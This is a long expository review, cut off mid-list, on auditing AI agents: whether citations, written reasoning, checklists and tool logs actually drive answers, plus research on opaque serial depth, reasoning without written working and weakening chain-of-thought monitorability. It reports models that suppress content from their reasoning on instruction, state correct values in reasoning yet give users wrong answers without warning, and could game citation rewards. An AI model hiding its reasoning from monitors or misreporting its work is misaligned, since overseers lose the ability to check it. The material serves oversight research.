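If a cited source produced an answer, removing it should often change the answer. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) ran this test in *Why Neighborhoods Matter* on agents that explore a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries about people, places and other things. They used 30 questions and set aside five that the underlying model could answer without the graph. The agents typically visited 10 to 12 entries per question and cited about two.

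For the agent with no special citation rules, accuracy fell from 76 to 36 percent when the researchers removed the cited entries. When they removed the same number of random entries instead, accuracy was 84 percent, so the cited entries did matter. But when the agent had only those entries to work with, its accuracy was 68 percent, and two versions with stricter citation rules fell below 30 percent. The citations evidently left out some of what the agents needed.

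Terrenzi and colleagues also conclude that entries the agent visited but didn't cite influenced its answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing those entries changed 32 percent of answers, while random removals changed 31 percent. Accuracy fell from 76 to 68 percent, but with 25 questions that is a difference of only two answers.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) isolates a single source more precisely. It deletes one document from one list of search results and replays the agent from that step, keeping everything before it unchanged. This can reveal the document's effect on later searches as well as on the answer.

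In law, a model often cites a rule or precedent to justify its verdict. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models by replacing the rule or precedent with an unrelated one while keeping the facts of the case the same. For example, they asked whether a set of facts violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, and then whether the same facts violated another. When required to name the rule or precedent that governed the case, the models named the correct one in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. Their verdicts changed less often, in 30 to 77 percent of cases on two sets of court decisions and 43 to 50 percent on contracts.

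The same facts can violate both articles or neither, so a verdict can correctly stay the same when the article is replaced. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the correct verdicts differ. To measure sensitivity to wording, they rephrased the question without changing its meaning. On one pair of articles, rephrasing changed 14 to 23 percent of verdicts, while replacing the article changed 31 to 59 percent. This indicates that the models responded to the article itself as well as to the wording.

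On a fourth dataset, CaseHOLD, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text unchanged. The verdict changed in at most 22 percent of cases. This is weak evidence that the models had ignored the precedent, because a careful lawyer might well give the same answer with the name replaced.

### Citations in larger search systems

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, on everyday questions. The model ran its own web searches, and the researchers stored the complete sessions. For 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact, they changed one page's presentation or position and had the model write the answer again.

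A page with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer than a version with the same facts in continuous prose. The total number of citations didn't rise, and the formatting had no clear effect on whether the model cited the page at all. Position mattered less than the original citation rates suggested. The model had cited 85 percent of the pages originally at the top of the results and 43 percent of those in fifth place, but moving a page above its rival raised its chance of a citation by about 8 percentage points in one experiment and not at all in another.

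Selvam and Ghosh stress that they measured which pages the model credited, not which ones it relied on. Still, their experiment shows that features unrelated to a page's facts can affect citations in a strong model too. When they repeated runs without changing anything, 15 percent of the decisions about whether to cite a page came out differently. Repeating the planting test on such a model will therefore require many runs with and without the planted words, since a single change in citation could be due to chance.

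Deep-research systems, which write long reports from many sources, add another difficulty. Several agents pass information along, so the one that writes the final sentence may have read only another agent's notes on the cited page. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked sentences in three open-source systems against the inputs of the agent that wrote them. They distinguished four errors:

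- The agent's inputs don't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on information that arrived without a citation.
- The sentence has no citation.
- The sentence lacks some of the citations it needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the report introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in the final text. About 31 percent of its errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer errors, which appeared in 1 to 15 percent of sampled sentences. Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the intermediate notes with excerpts from the sources and told the assembling agent not to use uncited information. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5 percentage points.

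These error rates come from a judge model, whose labels matched human annotators' labels for 38 of 50 sentences. The method also tests whether a cited passage supports the answer, not whether the model used the passage to produce it.

### Rewarding faithful citations

Some developers now include citations in the reward used to train agents. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards a search agent for backing each step towards its answer with a correct citation. This should reduce unsupported claims, but the agent can also earn the reward by citing a page it fetched after reaching its answer.

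*SelfCite* (2025) comes closer to rewarding faithfulness. Its training removes passages from the input and measures how much the probability of the model's statement changes. A passage is a good one to cite if removing it makes the statement much less likely. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's actions and rewards those that depend on the retrieved evidence. The paper reports better performance on seven benchmarks and less reasoning from prior knowledge.

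Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training and penalizing the agent whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute because it needs no judge model. But an agent could avoid the penalty by matching passages on meaning instead of wording, and still take its answers from its weights.

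## Tests of whether recorded steps and tool results drive the decision

In the planting test, researchers alter a passage and check whether the citation changes. They can also edit the steps a model writes down before it decides, or the results its tools return, and check whether the decision changes.

Many developers have a model fill in a form before it gives its verdict. A grading model may fill in a rubric, and a fact-checking model may answer a list of smaller questions. Such a form looks like an excellent record because a teacher can read it, correct an entry and expect the grade to match. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions match the edited form, using tasks where a fixed rule determines the right decision from the form's entries. Each edit therefore has exactly one correct outcome, which is rarely true of edits to free reasoning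 text.

### Editing a grading rubric

One task is to grade university chemistry answers. Students explain why removing each further electron from a silicon atom takes more energy, and why the fifth takes so much more than the fourth. The rubric has eight items, such as whether the student says that the third and fourth electrons feel the same core charge. The grade is the number of items the model marks as true.

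In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, marked seven checklist items as true and gave a grade of 7. Somov and colleagues changed one of those items to false and left the question and the student's answer unchanged. They presented the edited checklist as the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to write the grade. It wrote 6, as the edited checklist requires.

For another student, the model marked four checklist items as true but gave a 6, so the grade didn't match the checklist even before any edit. Somov and colleagues treat this checklist as implying a 6, but by their counting rule it implies a 4. When they substituted the correct checklist, which has two true items, the model gave a 2.

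Let m be the checklist the model wrote, y its decision, and C the rule that turns a checklist into a decision. After an edit, m* is the new checklist and y* the model's new decision. The model passes the full test only if

C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*

The case with seven true items passes, but the case with four true items fails because the original grade was inconsistent. The model still responded correctly to the edit in the failed case.

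### Results for twelve models

Somov and colleagues ran the test on four benchmarks with twelve open models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, all much less capable than today's best models. The table gives averages over the twelve.

| Benchmark | What the model writes, and the edit | Decision matches its own record | Decision matches the edited record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | A rubric; flip an item | 63% | 58% | 46% |
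| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions; flip answers | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | A query that checks the claim; change a column or operator | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | The value of each variable, line by line; change a value | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The researchers compare how often a decision matches the model's own record with how often it passes the full test. They report that consistency falls by about 18 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks when edits are counted, and by less on TabFact. They conclude that these records influence the model's decision but are not a stable basis for it.

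This measure somewhat exaggerates the effect of the edits. A model that sometimes miscounts has to count correctly twice to pass, so its score would fall even if it always tried to follow the checklist. If you compare the match with the original record to the match with the edited one, the fall is about 6 points for grading, 15 for fact-checking and 16 for code. On TabFact, where models often wrote queries that didn't fit their own verdicts, the match was better with the edited record.

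More capable models didn't always follow the edits more closely. On the code benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model matched the edited record in 26 percent of cases. The largest did so in only 17 percent, although it matched its own record in 74 percent. A program might, for example, add one to its input and double the result. With an input of 3, a correct trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. If a tester changes the trace to y = 7, a model that follows the trace should answer 14. But the program is still in the prompt, and a model that can work out the result directly will answer 8.

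The model may still have used its trace in the original run and rejected it only after the edit made it wrong. But it evidently had another way to get the output from the program, so an auditor can't assume that the recorded values produced the answer. For grading, where the total depends on the rubric, larger models tended to follow the edits better, with a match of 86 percent for Qwen3-32B.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is discouraging for a teacher who wants to fix a grade by correcting the rubric. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers could only correct records that the model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder cases.

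Some models may have taken the edits for mistakes, so Somov and colleagues told them that the record might have changed and that they should trust it above everything else. They describe the benefit as limited, which is true of the two eight-billion-parameter models they discuss most. But on fact-checking, three models with 14 to 70 billion parameters improved their scores on the full test from between 46 and 59 percent to between 65 and 76 percent. The largest model fell to 1 percent. Its accuracy also fell to zero on a two-way choice, so it was probably writing its verdicts in a form the scoring software couldn't read.

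### Handing the final step to a tool

In a second experiment, Somov and colleagues had eight models fill in the checklist but not give the verdict themselves. Each model instead passed its entries, such as [True, False, True], to a tool that applied the rule and returned the decision. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between self-consistency and the full test fell to three percentage points or less. Two small models kept gaps of 26 and 18 points on the grading task, apparently because they had trouble turning the checklist into a proper tool call.

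Part of this improvement is guaranteed by the test's design, because the tool computes the decision only from the logged arguments. A model therefore passes if it copies the edited checklist into the call. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty applying the rule. For the code benchmark, they infer that the tool blocked a shortcut from the program to the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because giving the final step to the tool removes both the model's need to apply the rule and its opportunity to take the shortcut.

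If an intermediary logs every call, anyone auditing the agent can still reproduce the decision by applying the rule to the logged arguments. But the decisions were often worse. On average, models got 82 percent of the fact-checking verdicts right without a checklist, 59 percent with one, and 50 percent when the tool computed the verdict from the checklist. Moving the final step to the tool also lowered accuracy from 49 to 28 percent on tables and from 40 to 30 percent on code, but accuracy on grading hardly changed. A model that writes a faulty query can still reach the right verdict by reading the table, but the tool can only run the query. Badly formed calls may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

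The arguments the model passes to a tool may still not reflect the evidence. Suppose the pharmacist's agent has to state whether clarithromycin inhibits the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin and whether the patient takes both drugs, and a tool issues a warning if both answers are yes. The log would show exactly why the warning appeared, but not whether the answer about the enzyme came from the interaction page or from the model's weights. The model could also have decided on a warning first and then filled in answers that produce one. Only an intervention test on the page itself could settle this.

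### Training models to follow the record

Somov and colleagues also trained two eight-billion-parameter models to follow edits to the record. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in each pair. The preferred response followed the edited record, and the other kept the original answer.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the full test from 52 to 73 percent for grading and from 30 to 37 percent for code. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12 points on code, though results varied widely between training runs, and at most 3 points elsewhere.

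The fact-checking result is the most troubling for an auditor. After training, Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict in 92 percent of cases, up from 63, and its verdicts matched its own checklists in 93 percent, up from 72. But its score on the full test fell from 31 to 29 percent. Someone who only compared checklists with verdicts would see a large improvement, even though the verdicts followed edited checklists no more often than before.

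### Wrong results from three tools

A checklist is the model's own work, whereas most access logs consist of results that came from outside. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested the influence of such results by falsifying them. They gave 14 models three kinds of task, each with its own tool:

- For 418 factual questions, agents searched the web, and another model rewrote the search results to support a chosen wrong answer.
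- For summaries of papers and novels, agents relied on a sub-agent, a second model that reported on one document at a time. Each report contained a false central claim.
- For arithmetic problems, agents ran code, and the software changed the size of the number that came back by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, sometimes also reversing its sign.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the planted content returned by a tool reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only for items the model gets right without the tool.

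| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better evidence of influence. Many of the planted search answers were out of date, such as the name of a former German chancellor, so a model with old knowledge might have given them anyway. But if a model normally answers correctly and gives the planted answer after reading the tool result, the result very probably caused the change. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after reading the altered results.

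The agents didn't accept every tool result. When the search results gave an answer that belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6 percent of the time. They adopted 56.3 percent of the wrong numbers from the code executor when the sign was right, but only 14.7 percent when the sign was reversed. So the model's own knowledge still affected whether a result was used in the answer.

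Yang and colleagues call this behaviour overreliance, and it is a real risk for users. For an auditor it is partly good news, because it shows that logged results often do drive answers. Agents were not always careless when they adopted the rewritten results, because the rewriting had removed the correct answer and left them only their memory to check the results against.

The 14 models are mostly small or medium-sized. In a shorter search test with 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the planted answer about half the time and had override rates of 33 to 40 percent. The effect clearly isn't limited to weak models, though newer models have since surpassed all four.

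### Right in the reasoning, wrong in the answer

Some agents wrote the correct value in their reasoning and then gave the user the wrong one. Yang and colleagues examined code-executor runs in which the agent's final answer was the planted wrong number. Two Qwen3 reasoning models had stated the correct value in 64 and 73 percent of these runs, and had noted some kind of conflict in 96 and 88 percent. In the corresponding search runs, they had stated the correct value in 28 and 18 percent.

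Users seldom learned of these doubts. Across the search and code tasks, 4.2 percent of the answers with planted content included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, a model that warned users unusually often, the figure was 1.5 percent.

An auditor who read only the reasoning in these code runs would often have expected the right answer, but the logged tool result was a better guide to what the agent told the user. The figures come from two models and cover only runs in which the agent reported the planted number, so they don't show how often a model that states the correct value in its reasoning goes on to report it. The GPT and Gemini models provided only summaries of their reasoning, and often not even those. The available summaries mentioned the correct value less often.

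The instructions may explain part of the mismatch. The prompt for the arithmetic task told agents to use the tool to solve the problem, and a model could treat this as an order to report the tool's number. When six of the models received the same wrong numbers in the user's message instead, they adopted 1.8 percent of them, compared with 40.2 percent from the tool. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all. For search results, adoption rates were similar, at 77.4 percent from the user and 75.4 percent from the tool.

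The call log sometimes showed signs of doubt that the answer lacked. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned wrong results than when it returned correct ones. Yang and colleagues also told agents to check suspicious results by a different method. This reduced adoption from 40.2 to 30.4 percent for code and from 75.4 to 70.0 percent for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked.

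### When a recorded item decides the outcome

The two studies seem at first to conflict. In tests by Somov and colleagues, strong models stuck with answers they could work out themselves, even when the record implied a different one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models that could do the arithmetic replaced about a third of their correct answers with a wrong number from a tool.

The source of the edited item probably matters. The strong code models had edited notes, along with everything they needed to solve the problem again. The arithmetic agents also had the whole problem, but the wrong number came from a tool they were told to use. This explanation is tentative because the tasks and most of the models differ, and neither team tried both kinds of edit on the same problems.

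A recorded item fully determines the output when software computes the output from it, and nearly does when the agent has no other good source. Yang and colleagues had agents answer multiple-choice questions about long documents that only a sub-agent could read. After the researchers falsified one decisive sentence in the sub-agent's report, the agents chose the answer that the false sentence supported 94.7 percent of the time.

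In other cases the model can also draw on the rest of its input and on its weights, and models that use the same tool can differ greatly in how much they depend on its results. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every image crop that a model requested with a random crop from the same picture. On the V* benchmark, DeepEyes was right about 83 percent of the time with either the requested or the random crops, while Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 91.1 to 30.4 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B fell partly because it detected that the crops were wrong and kept requesting new ones until it ran out of calls, but its accuracy was still well below normal when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

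Agents with similar logs can behave differently. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, had six models read cancer patients' charts through a tool and changed whether the chart recorded an operation. All six made seven or eight calls per case and retrieved much the same sections. On a scale where 1 means that the treatment advice always changed as it should, GPT-5.4 scored 0.05 and the best model scored 0.27. Medical reviewers found 29 of 49 sampled surgery edits medically incoherent, so leaving the advice unchanged may sometimes have been sensible. This makes the low scores less informative than the difference between the models.

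A record can influence an agent's decision without being necessary for it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a test in which researchers withheld one decisive record from three agents in 43 cases. The agents then took the action in question 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still took it in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. An auditor who saw that call in the log might assume that the agent had received the record, unless the log also stored the tool's result.

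An early item in a long run can also change what the agent looks up next. *Bridge Evidence* tests this for search results by replaying the run. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes the same test for reasoning, in which the tester replaces one step with a contradictory one and the agent redoes everything after it.

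## Measurements of what models do without asking

Tests that edit or remove recorded items cannot cover everything a model does, because a model can recall a fact or work something out inside the network without making a request or writing anything. To measure how much a model can do this way, researchers take away its tools, its written reasoning or both, and check what it still gets right.

### Tool calls that the model did not need

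*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a tool only when it needs one. Its 2,700 test tasks come in three levels of difficulty. Most models can do the easy ones unaided, such as multiplying 235 by 48 or naming the capital of France, but almost none can do the hard ones, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions or answering questions about events the researchers invented.

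Six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters called tools freely in tests where the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged it. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. An auditor who took each call as a sign that the model lacked the answer would often be wrong.

Telling the models to use tools sparingly removed useful calls along with useless ones. Qwen3-4B lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for every call per task that this instruction saved. Sun and colleagues also had the models reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote that it would call tools but never produced a valid call, so someone who read only its reasoning would have believed it had looked things up. Its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent.

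The researchers then had each model answer every task without tools, and marked the tasks it failed as needing a tool. Next they recorded the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute, at the end of the prompt and before any output. They used 900 training tasks to fit a probe, a simple formula that weights these numbers and returns a probability that the task needs a tool.

On 2,250 new tasks, the probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Within each difficulty level, the probe still scored at least 0.83. It may partly have learned which kinds of task usually need a tool, since training and testing used the same 15 kinds. Even so, the networks clearly contain information about whether a tool call is necessary, and that information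 often doesn't affect whether they make one.

Sun and colleagues applied this with software that reads the probe and begins the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. On Search-o1, a benchmark for agents that search while they reason, calls fell by up to 56 percent with no loss of accuracy.

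A developer could log the probe's score next to each call. If the score was very low when the pharmacist's agent searched for simvastatin and clarithromycin, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the agent fetched the page only to cite it. Nobody appears to have tried this. Logging the score requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies rarely give outsiders. A low score would also show only that the model could have answered without the page, and it may still have relied on it.

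A needless search can still change the answer, as it often did when Yang and colleagues tested models with falsified search results. When a page conflicts with the model's memory, an auditor may notice only if the model answers from memory, because the answer then disagrees with the page.

### How many steps fit between two words

A model can also reason without leaving a record, but the design of the network limits how much. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which produce each token by sending their input through a fixed stack of layers in what is called a forward pass. Later layers use the results of earlier ones but can't send anything back to them. A late result can reach the first layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. If a problem needs a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to write some of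 them down or fail.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this argument quantitative by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of elementary operations a system can carry out between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

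Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by four weights at once and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps.
- The second layer multiplies (1 step), adds four products (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four products (2 steps), which makes 3.

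The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both layers to eight units would raise it only to 11, because adding eight numbers takes one more step than adding four. Adding a third layer of four units instead would raise it to 13.

Suppose this network runs ten times, each time on its own previous output. The longest unread chain is still 9 steps if each output is a readable word, but it is 90 steps if the outputs are raw numbers that nobody can interpret.

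For a network that computes a function f, the formal definition is

depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P)

where C ranges over all circuits that compute f and P over the paths through each circuit. The definition excludes enormous circuits, because a giant table of every possible input and its answer would compute anything in very few steps. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical for a real network, so the published figures are upper bounds.

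Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,490 steps for the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which has one billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. Input length has little effect on these bounds; at its maximum, it accounts for only 120 of the smallest model's 4,490 steps.

These steps are single additions and multiplications, so 11,662 of them may amount to fairly few steps of ordinary reasoning. The figure also counts the steps available to a model, not the steps it uses. Some researchers have trained models to do several written steps in a single pass, which moves reasoning out of the text without changing the depth.

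### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Like the tiny network, some real designs run on their own raw outputs. In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of picking a token at the end of each pass. It can then reason for any number of passes without producing a word.

The table shows how opaque serial depth grows in the designs Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed. L is the number of layers, D the number of values in each hidden state, T the number of tokens and C the number of passes in the hidden chain.

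| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion, which redrafts a whole passage repeatedly, if each draft is readable | The depth of a single pass |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | C × L (log T + log D) |
| Any model with a lasting memory of hidden vectors | No limit in these terms |

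The last row concerns access records directly. If an agent stores hidden vectors in one session and loads them in the next, the harness can keep a complete and accurate log of every load. But nobody can read the vectors, and each may contain the result of long computation over many earlier sessions. Storing ordinary text notes instead doesn't increase the depth.

These calculations depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that an outsider can apply before training starts. A model's output counts as a readable point if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, if nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, and if nobody has altered the model to treat the outputs as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, their version of the measure is roughly

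depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the width, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width adds 240 steps, and doubling the number of layers doubles the total. If the same model fed its hidden state back to itself a thousand times, the depth would be nearly five million.

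According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Developers have instead made models reason for longer in text, which gives auditors more to read.

Under this rule, reasoning text that has turned into gibberish during training still counts as readable, because its tokens began as ordinary language. Low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through text, but a person may not be able to follow that text. Sheffield and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which performs some long but trivial chains of arithmetic.

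A new architecture does not necessarily make a model's reasoning unreadable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that DiffusionGemma, a Google model that generates text by redrafting it, keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. They warn that this may not hold for future models that reason in hidden vectors, especially after heavy training on outcomes alone.

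### Problems solved without written working

A model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, and only tests can show how much of that capacity it uses. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers estimated how long each task would take a person and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

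OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went well beyond that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the benchmarks. The model was prompted to give its answer as the first token, and a check confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
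|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Lookups that follow a chain of links | 63 | 100 |
| Questions about cause and effect | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The gains were largest on several tasks that require steps in sequence. In the lookup test, Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error. A pharmacist's agent needs a much shorter chain to infer the drug interaction from the two facts about CYP3A4, so a model like this could make the inference in a single pass without writing any of it down.

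Astra's overall time horizon is much less certain than these scores. It got at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, and the set has few long tasks that it fails, so the usual calculation gave an implausible estimate of two and a half hours. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. When they left out the benchmarks on which Astra's results barely varied, the estimate was 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

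A reader of the post objected that the assumption about the imaginary tasks largely determines the result, and the researchers accept that this is a serious limitation. Astra also received a different prompt from earlier models, which helped it answer without reasoning. The prompt may account for part of Astra's advantage, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 55 percent.

A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Astra's estimated horizon was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics and 15 seconds for KenKen, where each entry constrains many others. A long horizon can reflect stored knowledge as well as reasoning, because a person may need twenty minutes to find a method that the model recalls at once from similar problems in its training data.

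In a further experiment, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, and Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were the same for every problem and contained no information about its solution. Presumably they gave the network more positions at which to compute in parallel before it answered. The length of a log is therefore a poor guide to how much of the computation it describes.

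Government testers have reached similar results. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report on models it tests before release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

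One of its tests graded mathematics problems by how long a strong contest student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems estimated at about 40 minutes without written working, while the best earlier model had managed about 6 minutes. The 40-minute estimate fits reasonably well with the other group's estimate of 24 minutes for competition mathematics, which has a range of 17 to 41.

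The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the institute tested only models given explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often such omissions happen in ordinary use.

### Better prediction and more layers

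Models may come to do more unwritten reasoning even if developers don't aim for it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how each stage of a model's development affects how well it reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

They found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the network after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

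perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reducing this number is the main aim of pretraining.

Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Later training had more effect on models' control over their written reasoning, and both reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control. Wang, Low and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more capable.

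The December 2026 blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by draganover, collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated. Perplexity tends to fall as developers use more data and larger networks, so the correlation doesn't establish that better prediction alone is the cause. The cause may matter little to an auditor, because developers usually improve all three together. Draganover asks every leading company to publish both figures for its models, as OpenAI has done.

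Discussion of whether a leading model already reasons in hidden vectors has centred on Astra. Fortune (2026) reported, following the technology publication The Information, that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which would mean that part of its reasoning doesn't appear in natural language. The reports describe a looped transformer, which sends its hidden state through some of its layers several times before producing a token.

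Looping is a much smaller step than an open-ended chain of hidden vectors. A stack of 60 layers that runs twice has about the same depth as an ordinary stack of 120, and the model still has to produce a token after the second pass. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who wrote an explainer on the technique, points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but so would making an ordinary model larger.

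*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as responding that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra can't be running hidden chains of hundreds of passes. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant reason for the decline in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, but they say the cause is unclear.

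No leading model is publicly known to replace its written reasoning with a long chain of hidden vectors. Outsiders can't rule this out for closed models, because companies keep their architectures secret. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report each model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public design. This would reveal such a change without disclosing the rest of the architecture.

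### Facts that still have to be fetched

Unwritten reasoning can only work on information the model has. An agent cannot work out a patient's latest kidney results, a safety warning issued this morning or the contents of a hospital's own drug list by reasoning more deeply. For the hard knowledge tasks in When2Tool, Sun and colleagues invented people, events and algorithms that could not be in any training data, so a model had to call the tool to get the answer.

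An access record is therefore most complete for facts that are private, recent or very specific. But even if no log contains a patient's kidney results, the agent may have inferred in a single pass that the kidneys are failing, for example from a prescription for a drug given mainly to dialysis patients.

What a model can answer without a search also changes with each new model. Today's safety warning may be in the training data of next year's model, which could then repeat it without looking it up. Keeping facts out of the weights, as Zhao and colleagues do, would slow this change for chosen facts, but so far only small models work that way.

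An auditor can also use invented facts to test the log itself. A hospital could add a fictitious drug to its database, with interactions that appear nowhere else, and ask the agent about it. If the agent gives the right interactions but no log entry contains them, the agent got the information by a route that nobody was recording.

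## What logs of working agents show and miss

An access log usually contains the call a model wrote and the result that came back. Several programs handle the call in between, and any of them can change it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to shell calls, the typed commands coding agents use to run other programs.

### From the written call to the program that runs

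They divide the path into five steps. Suppose an agent on Windows wants to save a change with Git, a program that keeps a history of files. It writes `git commit -m 'Fix "dose" field'`, where the part in single quotes is a message describing the change. With PowerShell 5.1, a Windows command program, the following happens:

1. The harness packs the command into a structured message.
2. A wrapper, a small piece of software around the command program, hands the text to PowerShell.
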